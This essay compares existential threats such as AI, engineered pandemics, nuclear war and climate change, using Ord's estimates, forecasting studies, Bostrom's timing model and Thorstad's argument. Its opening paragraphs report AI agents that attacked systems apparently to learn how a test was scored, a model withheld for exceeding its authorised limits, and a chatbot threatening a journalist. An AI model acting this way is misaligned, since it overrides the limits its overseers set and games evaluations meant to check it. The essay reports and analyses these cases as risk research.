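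OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Ng described the events at Hugging Face as "engineering problems to be solved". He compared AI to aviation, where engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He credited OpenAI with taking agent security more seriously afterwards. He warned companies against blaming a rogue AI for their own mistakes, saying this would be like blaming a hammer when a person dents a wall.

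The hammer comparison works for legal responsibility but is a poor description of what happened. A person using a hammer chooses what to hit, whereas OpenAI had to investigate to learn that its own agents had carried out the attack.

Others see an early form of the danger they have long predicted. According to NDTV Profit, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in September that AI might derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if no human had bad intentions. METR thought the July attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. This fits the first part of Hinton's warning, because to score well, the agents pursued a subgoal their makers had not intended. It falls far short of the second part, because nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to take power from humanity or harm anyone.

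The incident was both an engineering failure and a mild case of what people like Hinton and Russell fear. The disagreement is about whether engineers' fixes will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Ng can point to a 2023 case in which a Microsoft chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it, and Microsoft succeeded in correcting its behavior. The agents of 2026 did more damage than that chatbot, though two cases are too few to show a trend.

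Ng's comparison with aviation has a more serious limit. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because other planes keep flying. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people cannot rely on this method for the most powerful technologies, since some mistakes would be too severe to recover from. Nobody would want to go through one nuclear holocaust to learn how to prevent another. Ng's method has worked reasonably well for AI so far because every failure has been recoverable, but it gives no assurance about the first unrecoverable failure.

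The pauses are some evidence that competition has not yet made restraint impossible. OpenAI delayed its own work while its rivals could continue, and Huang had argued that companies can move quickly and still pause when a system is unsafe. But the August pause came after the attack, lasted only two weeks and covered only part of OpenAI's training. A company can pause in this way only if it notices that something has gone wrong, which took OpenAI a week in July.

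The incidents also change the balance that Ord described in 2014. Researchers then had to imagine how a capable agent might escape its makers' control, and much of what they imagined could have been irrelevant. They can now study agents that have acted outside their limits, so they have less reason to wait for a clearer view. How much this teaches them about superintelligence depends on how closely it resembles these agents, and the resemblance is likely to be much greater if it arrives in 2032 than in 2080.

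## Allowing for threats that affect one another

The published tables give each threat its own row, but the threats can affect one another. AI could help somebody make a pathogen, a war could wreck an agreement to develop AI slowly, and a safe superintelligence might protect people from most of the other threats. A change in the estimate for one threat should therefore often change the estimates for others, and the total risk depends partly on which threat arrives first.

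### Risk factors and double counting

A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. To measure its effect, researchers compare the probability of the catastrophe if the factor is present with the probability if it is absent.

An AI-assisted pandemic is a good example. Imagine 1,000 ways in which the century could go, using invented figures. In half of them, AI can give real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. An engineered pandemic ends humanity in 14 of those 500 futures (2.8%), but in only 6 of the 500 without such help (1.2%). The overall risk is:

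P(pandemic) = 2.8% × 50% + 1.2% × 50% = 2%

In another 30 futures, an AI system takes over against everybody's wishes, so 50 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe. If AI researchers count the 8 extra pandemics as AI risk, they get 38 catastrophes. If biologists count all 20 pandemics, the two figures add up to 58, because the 8 are counted twice. If each group leaves the 8 to the other, the total is only 42.

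A rule with two parts avoids both mistakes:

- Put every catastrophe in one row, according to who chose it. If people used AI as a tool, the catastrophe belongs with the weapon they made. If an AI acted against the wishes of the people running it, the catastrophe belongs under AI, even if the AI used a pathogen. An accident that nobody chose belongs with whatever escaped.
- Show AI's effect on the other rows in a separate column, and never add that column to the total.

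The second part is necessary because the effects of risk factors overlap. Suppose the 8 extra pandemics also required a company that sold DNA without checking its customers. Removing either the AI or the careless company would have prevented all 8, so each has an effect of 8, even though only 8 extra pandemics occurred.

The rule is hard to apply to existing estimates. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI may include deliberate misuse, for example, so an AI-assisted pandemic could be in his AI row, his pandemic row or both. But the rule helps avoid counting risk from other threats under superintelligence. Someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help doesn't need a superintelligence, and could do it decades before one exists.

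### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Ord explains that wider access to biology is dangerous, even though very few people want to cause a catastrophe, because as more people become able to make a pandemic weapon, the chance grows that at least one of them wants to use it. If one capable person in 10 million would try in a given year, the annual chance of an attempt is about 0.01% with 1,000 capable people and about 1% with 100,000.

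Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to put figures on AI's part in this. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their forecasts for 13 hypothetical advances in language models, and for several safeguards. These are the median experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study:

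| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The AI safeguards look harder to achieve, because companies have already released capable models that anyone can download and modify.

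A separate model, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, produced an increase of similar size in the risk from lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%.

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% does not justify multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics by five, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. AI's ability in virology may also not account for the whole increase. Someone who learned that AI had matched the best virologists by early 2026 might conclude that AI was advancing quickly in general, and raise the forecast partly for that reason.

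### A laboratory trial of novices

The best direct test of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work of making a virus found almost no benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

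A difference of one person means very little, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 40% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results leaned towards AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

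Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. An analysis of the trial's transcripts by the research organisations RAND and SecureBio, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices had little chance of noticing these errors. The analysis concluded that more than a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back.

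The forecast and the trial are consistent because they answer different questions. Williams and colleagues asked about epidemics that anyone, including trained scientists, might cause if AI reached certain abilities. Hong and colleagues measured how much one generation of models helped beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people with some training may benefit more, since they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. The review also cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it.

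Still, there is reason to doubt the 1.5%. The troubleshooting test in that scenario was the Virology Capabilities Test, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The condition that was supposed to multiply the risk by five had therefore been met, yet the novices in the trial, who had access to o3 among other models, were hardly any better off in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a similar gap on the test itself, where novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. A model's high score on this test is probably weak evidence that beginners are about to become dangerous.

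Parry, Williams and colleagues connected the two kinds of evidence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 forecasters about the trial before the results were known, then surveyed 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecast probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median was 0.7%. They evidently thought that AI's help in the laboratory mattered, but that an attacker would still face many other obstacles.

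Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test that compared the developer's new model with a rival, Kimi K3, but the novices in it only wrote plans. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but a small sample with a large outlier can't establish that. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

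### Nuclear war and climate change

AI could make nuclear war more likely through its effects on early warning (the radars and satellites that detect an attack) and command (the people who decide how to respond). It could also make war less likely, since good software might be more reliable than a tired operator at telling a flock of geese from an attack. But nobody can train or test such software on a real nuclear attack.

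An officer who trusts the software too much also stops being a separate check on it. Suppose the software mistakes one false alarm in 100 for an attack, and an officer who judges independently makes the same mistake equally often. Both will be wrong about one false alarm in 10,000. If the officer always accepts the software's verdict, both will be wrong about one in 100. These numbers are invented, and there is no good estimate of how much AI has changed the risk so far.

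The race to build superintelligence could be a more important cause of war than any warning system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that systems close to AGI might raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage might prefer to attack first. The resulting catastrophe would be classed as nuclear war under the counting rule, although AI would have caused the conflict.

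On Ord's figures, even a large effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war would not change the order of existential threats. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Tripling that would add only 0.2 percentage points, leaving nuclear war far below engineered pandemics. In a ranking of global catastrophes, where nuclear war starts much higher, the same tripling could put it first.

Climate change might affect AI risk indirectly. Droughts, failed harvests and migration could worsen relations between countries, which would then find it harder to agree on limits for AI. The link from climate to worse relations is the weaker one, because conflicts have many causes and researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the weather. The difficulty of reaching agreement when relations are bad has a recent parallel in nuclear arms control. When Ord described the approaching end of New START,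 he pointed out that the United States and Russia would have to negotiate a replacement while fighting a proxy war in Ukraine.

A threat's indirect effect can be small and still exceed its direct risk. If an international agreement would reduce the risk from AI from 12% to 8%, and climate change lowers the chance of getting one by 10 percentage points, then climate change adds 0.4 points to AI risk. That is four times the 0.1% that Ord gave it as a threat in its own right. Both inputs are guesses, so the result is a reason to look at the indirect effects of climate change, but it doesn't establish how far climate change should move up the list.

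### Why the order of arrival matters

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could reduce the other risks. Bostrom suggests that it could warn of the consequences of major decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If so, humanity would be better off if superintelligence arrived before the other threats, provided it would be equally safe whenever it arrived.

Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics illustrate this. If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it may remove the danger from pandemics, in which case the total risk is just the 10% from AI. If people have to live through the whole pandemic risk first and then survive AI as well, the total is 1 − (0.967 × 0.9), or about 13%. The total is three points higher even though neither threat is more dangerous in itself.

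Delaying superintelligence therefore has a downside even for someone who cares only about existential risk. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 7% a century for everything else. (Adding up his other rows gives nearly 9%, probably because he rounded them.) If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over 20 years. A 20-year delay is then worth it only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to 8%.

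That target is modest if safety research works at all, since it requires removing only about a seventh of the danger in two decades. The same arithmetic applies if superintelligence is late for technical reasons. An arrival in 2080 would first expose people to more than 50 years of the other risks, which add up to nearly four points, so the late-century claim is not entirely good news even if it is true.

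### How long a delay would be worth it

Bostrom mentions a simple model for choosing the best date. People should keep waiting until the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch improves has fallen to the annual risk from everything else. If the other risks are 0.07% a year and the AI risk starts at 10%, the model gives these results:

| Share of the remaining AI risk removed each year | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
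|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 10% |
| 1% | 43 years | 6.5% |
| 10% | 26 years | 0.7% |
| 50% | 7 years | 0.1% |

In the first row, a year of waiting removes 0.05 points of AI risk but adds about 0.06 points of other risk, so it isn't worth waiting at all. The longest delay comes when progress is slow but useful, because fast progress soon leaves little danger to remove.

These results depend on several assumptions:

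- A safe superintelligence ends all the other risks at once and permanently.
- The other risks stay constant. Bostrom expects them to grow as new technologies appear, which would make later years of delay more expensive.
- People use the delay to make AI safer. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the AI risk could rise.
- Ord's 7% describes a world that is still waiting. His estimates presumably allow for some chance that superintelligence arrives this century and reduces the other risks, so the risk without it may be higher.

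Bostrom's own paper recommends much shorter delays, usually a few years at most, because it considers only the interests of people alive today, who will nearly all die of disease or old age unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest example, they have 40 years left on average, but a safe superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

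Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year, some 35 times the existential risk in the table. At that rate, the best delay would be zero in the first three rows and about 18 months in the last. So the paper's case for haste rests on ordinary deaths and barely addresses existential risk. Bostrom left that analysis for later work, and in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that other important factors would affect the best date. He also notes that his 2003 work found very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent.

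One part of Bostrom's argument does carry over to existential risk. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. A year's pause would therefore achieve more then than now, which is why he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he also thinks the world may be most dangerous at that point, because AI could help people make weapons and there would be no superintelligence to defend against them.

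Biological safeguards would make such a pause less risky. Suppose AI multiplied Ord's figure for engineered pandemics by five, the same ratio as in the epidemic forecasts. The non-AI risks would come to about 20% a century, and a 20-year pause would carry four percentage points of risk instead of 1.5. If safeguards meant that AI raised the pandemic figure by only a third, as the experts' figures suggest, the pause would carry about 1.6 points. The ratio for epidemics may not hold for existential catastrophes, but screening DNA orders would still give people more time to work on AI.

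### Would a superintelligence solve political problems?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, disputes the calculation's assumption that other threats persist because people aren't clever enough to remove them. Climate change is hard to stop largely because huge numbers of people and organisations would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and the chapter argues that there may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find. It also objects to proposals to accept more emissions now in order to build AI faster, in the hope that AI will repair the climate later.

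This is a strong objection to that gamble, since governments already know how to reduce emissions and often choose not to. But it makes little difference to the delay calculation, because climate change and nuclear war, the two most political threats, make up only 0.2 percentage points of Ord's 7%. Even if a superintelligence could do nothing about either, a 20-year delay would add almost as much risk as before.

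The objection matters more if it also applies to pandemics and unforeseen risks. Superintelligence could probably design better vaccines and detectors, but after Covid-19 governments were slow to pay even for the defences they already had. If politics limited a superintelligence to removing half of the non-AI risk, a 20-year delay would add half as much risk, about 0.75 points, and a smaller gain in safety would justify waiting.

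A superintelligence might get around political obstacles by persuading people, or by inventing something so cheap that they no longer had to sacrifice anything. For example, countries wouldn't need a treaty to adopt clean energy that cost less than coal. A superintelligence might also force governments to cooperate, but a machine able to do that could overrule them on everything else. People would then have escaped the other threats but lost control of their future.

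## Turning the estimates into a ranking

Ord's figures make AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics over a century. Whether AI is also the greater danger before 2050 depends on how much of its risk falls in those years.

### The break-even share

Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 chance in 30 of causing an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020. If the risk is the same every year, the first 30 years carry 30% of it, or about 1%. He gave AI 10% over the same hundred years. AI therefore ties with engineered pandemics by 2050 if a tenth of its risk falls before then. The general rule is:

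Break-even share = rival's risk by 2050 ÷ AI's risk over the whole period

Nuclear war and climate change, at 1 in 1,000 each, would carry about 0.03% by 2050. AI needs only 0.3% of its risk to fall before 2050 to match either of them. If the share is exactly a tenth, Ord's figures give this order for 2020 to 2050:

1. AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, at about 1% each.
2. His group of other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, at 0.6%.
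3. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, at 0.03% each.

Someone who thinks 99% of the danger from AI falls after 2050 would still put the risk from AI before then at 0.1%, below pandemics but above nuclear war.

The 2022 tournament allows a better test, because its forecasters gave separate figures for 2050. Hadshar lists the 2050 figures for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists them for nuclear war. About 28 of the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 fall before the end of 2050, so if a threat's risk were spread evenly, 36% of it would fall by then. The table assumes this even spread for AI's strongest rival and compares the break-even share with the share the forecasters expected.

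| Outcome | Forecasters | Strongest rival | Break-even share | Share of AI risk they put before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 7% | 8% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | Engineered pathogens | 12% | 37% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 67% | 34% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | Domain experts | Nuclear war | 24% | 42% |

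AI ranks first by 2050 in every row except the third. In that row, the superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI for the whole century, so AI could match it by 2050 only if most of AI's risk came early.

The order also changes with the date. The domain experts thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030 (1% against 0.35%), but that AI was more likely to cause one by 2050 (5% against 3.4%). The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely at every date, though the gap narrowed, from 50 times as likely by 2030 to 2.5 times by 2050 and less than twice by 2100.

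### If the rival's risk is not spread evenly

In the tournament's nuclear forecasts, the risk is not spread evenly over the century. The superforecasters put 46% of the century's risk of nuclear catastrophe before 2050, but only 14% of its risk of nuclear extinction. For the domain experts, the shares were 43% and 22%.

An early peak in catastrophe risk makes some sense, since some participants thought the war in Ukraine and tension between China and the United States had made the early 2020s unusually dangerous. The late extinction risk is harder to explain. Larger arsenals could shift the risk later, but the superforecasters expected only about 6% more warheads in 2040 than in 2024. They may have found it hard to divide such a tiny probability between periods.

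Using the superforecasters' own nuclear figures instead of the even spread lowers AI's break-even share for extinction from 7% to under 3%, and its narrow lead becomes threefold. For catastrophe, the break-even share rises from 67% to 86%. The order stays the same in both cases.

Nobody in the tournament gave a 2050 figure for engineered pathogens, so how that risk is distributed over time is a guess. The danger could come early if AI soon makes pathogens easier to produce and defences catch up later. If 60% of Ord's pandemic risk fell before 2050, 20% of his AI risk would have to fall before then to match it. If the danger grew slowly and only 10% of the pandemic risk came before 2050, the matching share of AI risk would be about 3%.

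Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and another 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, in line with the expert panel's forecasts from 2026, and that it is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whenever it arrives. If the catastrophe comes ten years after AGI, about 30% of the risk falls before 2050. The share drops to the target of a tenth only if the gap is roughly 20 years. A person could therefore expect most of the danger after 2050 and still rank AI first for the years before it.

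A threat whose total risk is several times its rival's falls below that rival in a near-term ranking only if almost all of its risk comes late. Ord thought each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If AI's total were three times higher and the pandemic total three times lower, the break-even share would be about 1%. If the errors went the other way, it would be 90%. Someone who took Fodor's far lower estimate for AI and kept Ord's evenly spread figure for pandemics could not put AI first, even if all of AI's risk came before 2050. Most people who disagree about AI's rank before 2050 probably disagree more about its total risk than about its timing.

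### Ranking by the value of extra work

A government or donor also needs to know where more effort would do the most good. If two threats are equally tractable, an extra dollar does more good on the one with the higher ratio of risk to current spending.

Spending is hard to compare. 80,000 Hours measures climate work in dollars but AI safety work in people, and for nuclear risk the clearest figure is the share of funding that the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. Even totals in the same currency would cover different things. A company that trains a model to follow instructions is both doing safety research and improving its product, and a government that builds influenza vaccine factories is also preparing for engineered diseases.

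We can instead ask how large a gap in spending would reverse the order. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change. If the two problems were equally tractable, AI safety would need 100 times as much money before an extra dollar did more good on climate. Philanthropic spending on climate is $6–10 billion a year, so AI safety would need $600 billion to $1 trillion a year. AI is only three times as dangerous as pandemics on these figures, so a threefold difference in spending or tractability would be enough to reverse their order.

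The next table shows how this could happen. The risks are Ord's estimates, and the climate spending is the middle of the published range for philanthropic spending. The other figures are invented.

| Threat | Risk over a century | Spending a year | Share of the risk removed by 1% more spending | Value of an extra dollar (AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | $500 million | 0.2% | 1.3 |
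| AI | 10% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | $50 million | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | $8 billion | 0.2% | 0.0025 |

Pandemics rank above AI because, in this example, they receive half as much money and are twice as tractable. Nuclear war poses one-hundredth of AI's risk, but work on reducing it has 40% of the value per dollar of AI work because so few people fund it. Climate change remains last, but this ranking counts only existential risk. A donor who also cared about crop failures and flooded homes would have other good reasons to fund climate work.

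There is some evidence about how tractable the risk of nuclear war is. In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters judged how far particular policies would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. One policy was a "failsafe review", in which a nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could be launched by accident and fixes them. According to *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a presentation of the same study, the specialists thought such reviews would cut the risk by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 10%. The specialists put the risk at 5%, so they expected this policy to lower it by one percentage point.

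A 20% cut is a lot for what sounds like a cheap measure, but it matters less in a ranking of existential threats. It would lower Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war by 0.02 percentage points, and cutting his 10% for AI by only 0.2% would achieve the same.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts expected safeguards to undo most of the epidemic risk that AI adds. Forecasters would find a similar estimate harder to make for superintelligence, because they would have to judge a safeguard for a machine that nobody has built. A donor who insists on measured results will therefore tend to favour work on pandemics and nuclear war, though one who accepts rough guesses may still prefer work on AI.

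Ord's table also gives a reason for work that does not target any named threat. Because Ord rates unforeseen and other human-made risks so highly, Aird suggests in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that general measures, such as helping institutions make better decisions, may deserve more emphasis. However, it is hard to tell whether such measures are reducing the risk.

The ranking may hardly matter to an individual choosing what to work on. Hadshar notes that personal fit can outweigh everything else, and a good virologist would probably achieve more by working on pandemics than by becoming a mediocre AI researcher.

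### Thorstad's argument about persistent risk

So far, a percentage point of existential risk has counted the same however dangerous later centuries are. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that later danger makes a great difference. He thinks high existential risk weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. People who make that case often say the risk is very high, at around 20% a century, and assume that the high figure strengthens their argument.

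He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and extinction ends all value. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ r. At a risk of 20% a century, that is five centuries' worth. At 2%, it is 50.
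2. Work that removes a fraction f of this century's risk makes survival more likely by f × r.
3. The value of the work is (f × r) × (v ÷ r), which equals f × v.

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten percentage points of risk and saves a future worth five centuries, so it is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk prevents only one point but saves a future worth 50 centuries, so it is worth the same. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

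Thorstad then makes the model more generous by assuming that each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. With risk at 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. At 0.2%, the same cut is worth 50 centuries. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk started at 20%.

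This argument mostly leaves the order of existential threats unchanged, because it reduces the value of preventing extinction by the same factor whatever the cause. It lowers the priority of the whole list relative to other problems. It also narrows the gap between extinction and disasters that humanity survives, which raises the priority of nuclear war relative to AI.

The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad agrees that reducing the risk would then still have astronomical value, if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low. The table applies his formula to a risk of 20% a century that later falls to 0.1%.

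| Length of the dangerous period | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 100 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 14 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 2 centuries |
| 50 centuries | Half a century |

In the last row, humanity has almost no chance of reaching safety, so the result is the same as if the danger were permanent.

Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, sets out three reasons for expecting the risk to fall and Thorstad's answers to them.

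The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad considers two precise versions. In one, countries learn to act together, and in the other, governments learn to care about future generations. He doubts that either would bring the risk below 1% a century. Some countries already contain about 15% of the world's people, so they would suffer much of the harm from extinction even without cooperation. His reasoning is presumably that perfect cooperation would make their motive to prevent it only about seven times stronger. Governments are also unlikely to be much more patient than their voters.

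The second, which Thorstad considers the best, comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In it, poor societies accept danger in return for growth, but richer ones spend more on safety, so risk rises and then falls. Thorstad replies that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks seem to come from new technology. The model also describes what societies ought to do, which may differ from what they actually do. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his argument, notes that the model also depends heavily on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

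The third is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but much less against a hostile superintelligence or a determined bioterrorist, since either could follow the settlers.

A fourth reason is Bostrom's suggestion that a safe superintelligence could keep the other risks low. If he is right, the dangerous period might last only until the first superintelligence arrives, and work on AI would have a special place in the ranking because it could decide whether the danger ever ends. But this assumes that people can build such a machine safely and that it will stay safe for thousands of years, and much of the dispute is about whether they can and whether it will.

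Even a small chance that the danger is temporary can affect people's decisions. Someone who gives the first row of the table a one-in-ten chance should value halving this century's risk at ten centuries or more, at least 20 times the value under the simple model. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires a short time of perils to be very unlikely, but his replies show only that the arguments for it are weak. Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* extends the model to risks that change in more complicated ways and to safety work whose effects last for different lengths of time. That seems better than choosing between permanent danger and a single drop in risk.

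### Does a high rank distract from present harms?

Some critics think that ranking superintelligence high is harmful. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that extinction by a rogue AI should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, more attention to extinction would mean less for surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, because governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about.

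In their best example, a government might restrict the free release of AI models to stop a dangerous AI from spreading, but the restriction could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and thought some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, would also help with present problems.

Brookings made a similar argument about limited resources in July 2025. It relied partly on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is hard to maintain after METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but the point about limited resources does not depend on it.

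*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this draws attention away from real harms. Each step could fail. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. More investment might also draw more attention to present harms. The paper grants that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could certainly be a distraction.

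Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the argument directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

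As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been chance. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, these ratings would have fallen. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

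In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect, which is a good reason to discount the earlier result. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the effect could still differ between the two countries.

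These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not quickly make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about government budgets. A survey respondent can raise both ratings, but a minister with a fixed budget has to take money from one programme to fund another. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

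A better test would be whether governments that took up existential risk then spent less on enforcing privacy or discrimination law than similar governments that did not. If they did, the critics would have a strong case that publicising a ranking does harm, but the ranking could still be correct. The harm would also not be specific to superintelligence, since campaigns about nuclear war or pandemics compete for the same ministers' time.

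### A checklist for published rankings

Five questions will expose most of the problems in a published ranking of existential threats.

1. What outcome do the figures cover? A table of biological risks from the Forecasting Research Institute lists extinction forecasts beside a Metaculus estimate of 0.17% for the death of more than 95% of humanity. A disaster that killed 95% of people today would leave about 400 million alive. The institute warns readers that the outcomes differ, but people who copy a table often leave out the warning.
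2. What period do they cover? Ord's figures run to 2120 and the tournament's to 2100. For an evenly spread threat, the extra 20 years add about a quarter to the total. If superintelligence is late, they could add more to its row than to any other.
3. Who produced the numbers, and how many people were there? "Domain experts" can be a very small group. In the tournament, the expert forecast of the world's nuclear stockpile came from one person, and eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students.
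4. Does any catastrophe appear in two rows? The institute suggests that its biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, which other participants might have counted under AI. It helps to add up the rows and compare the sum with the stated total. A sum well above the total suggests double counting. The superforecasters' named threats add up to about 0.5% for extinction, against a total of 1%, so they may have put about half the danger outside the list, though medians need not add up exactly.
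5. Does the order survive a reasonable change in the figures? Multiply or divide each estimate by three, and move some of the risk to before or after 2050. If either change puts a different threat first, the top two are better described as tied.
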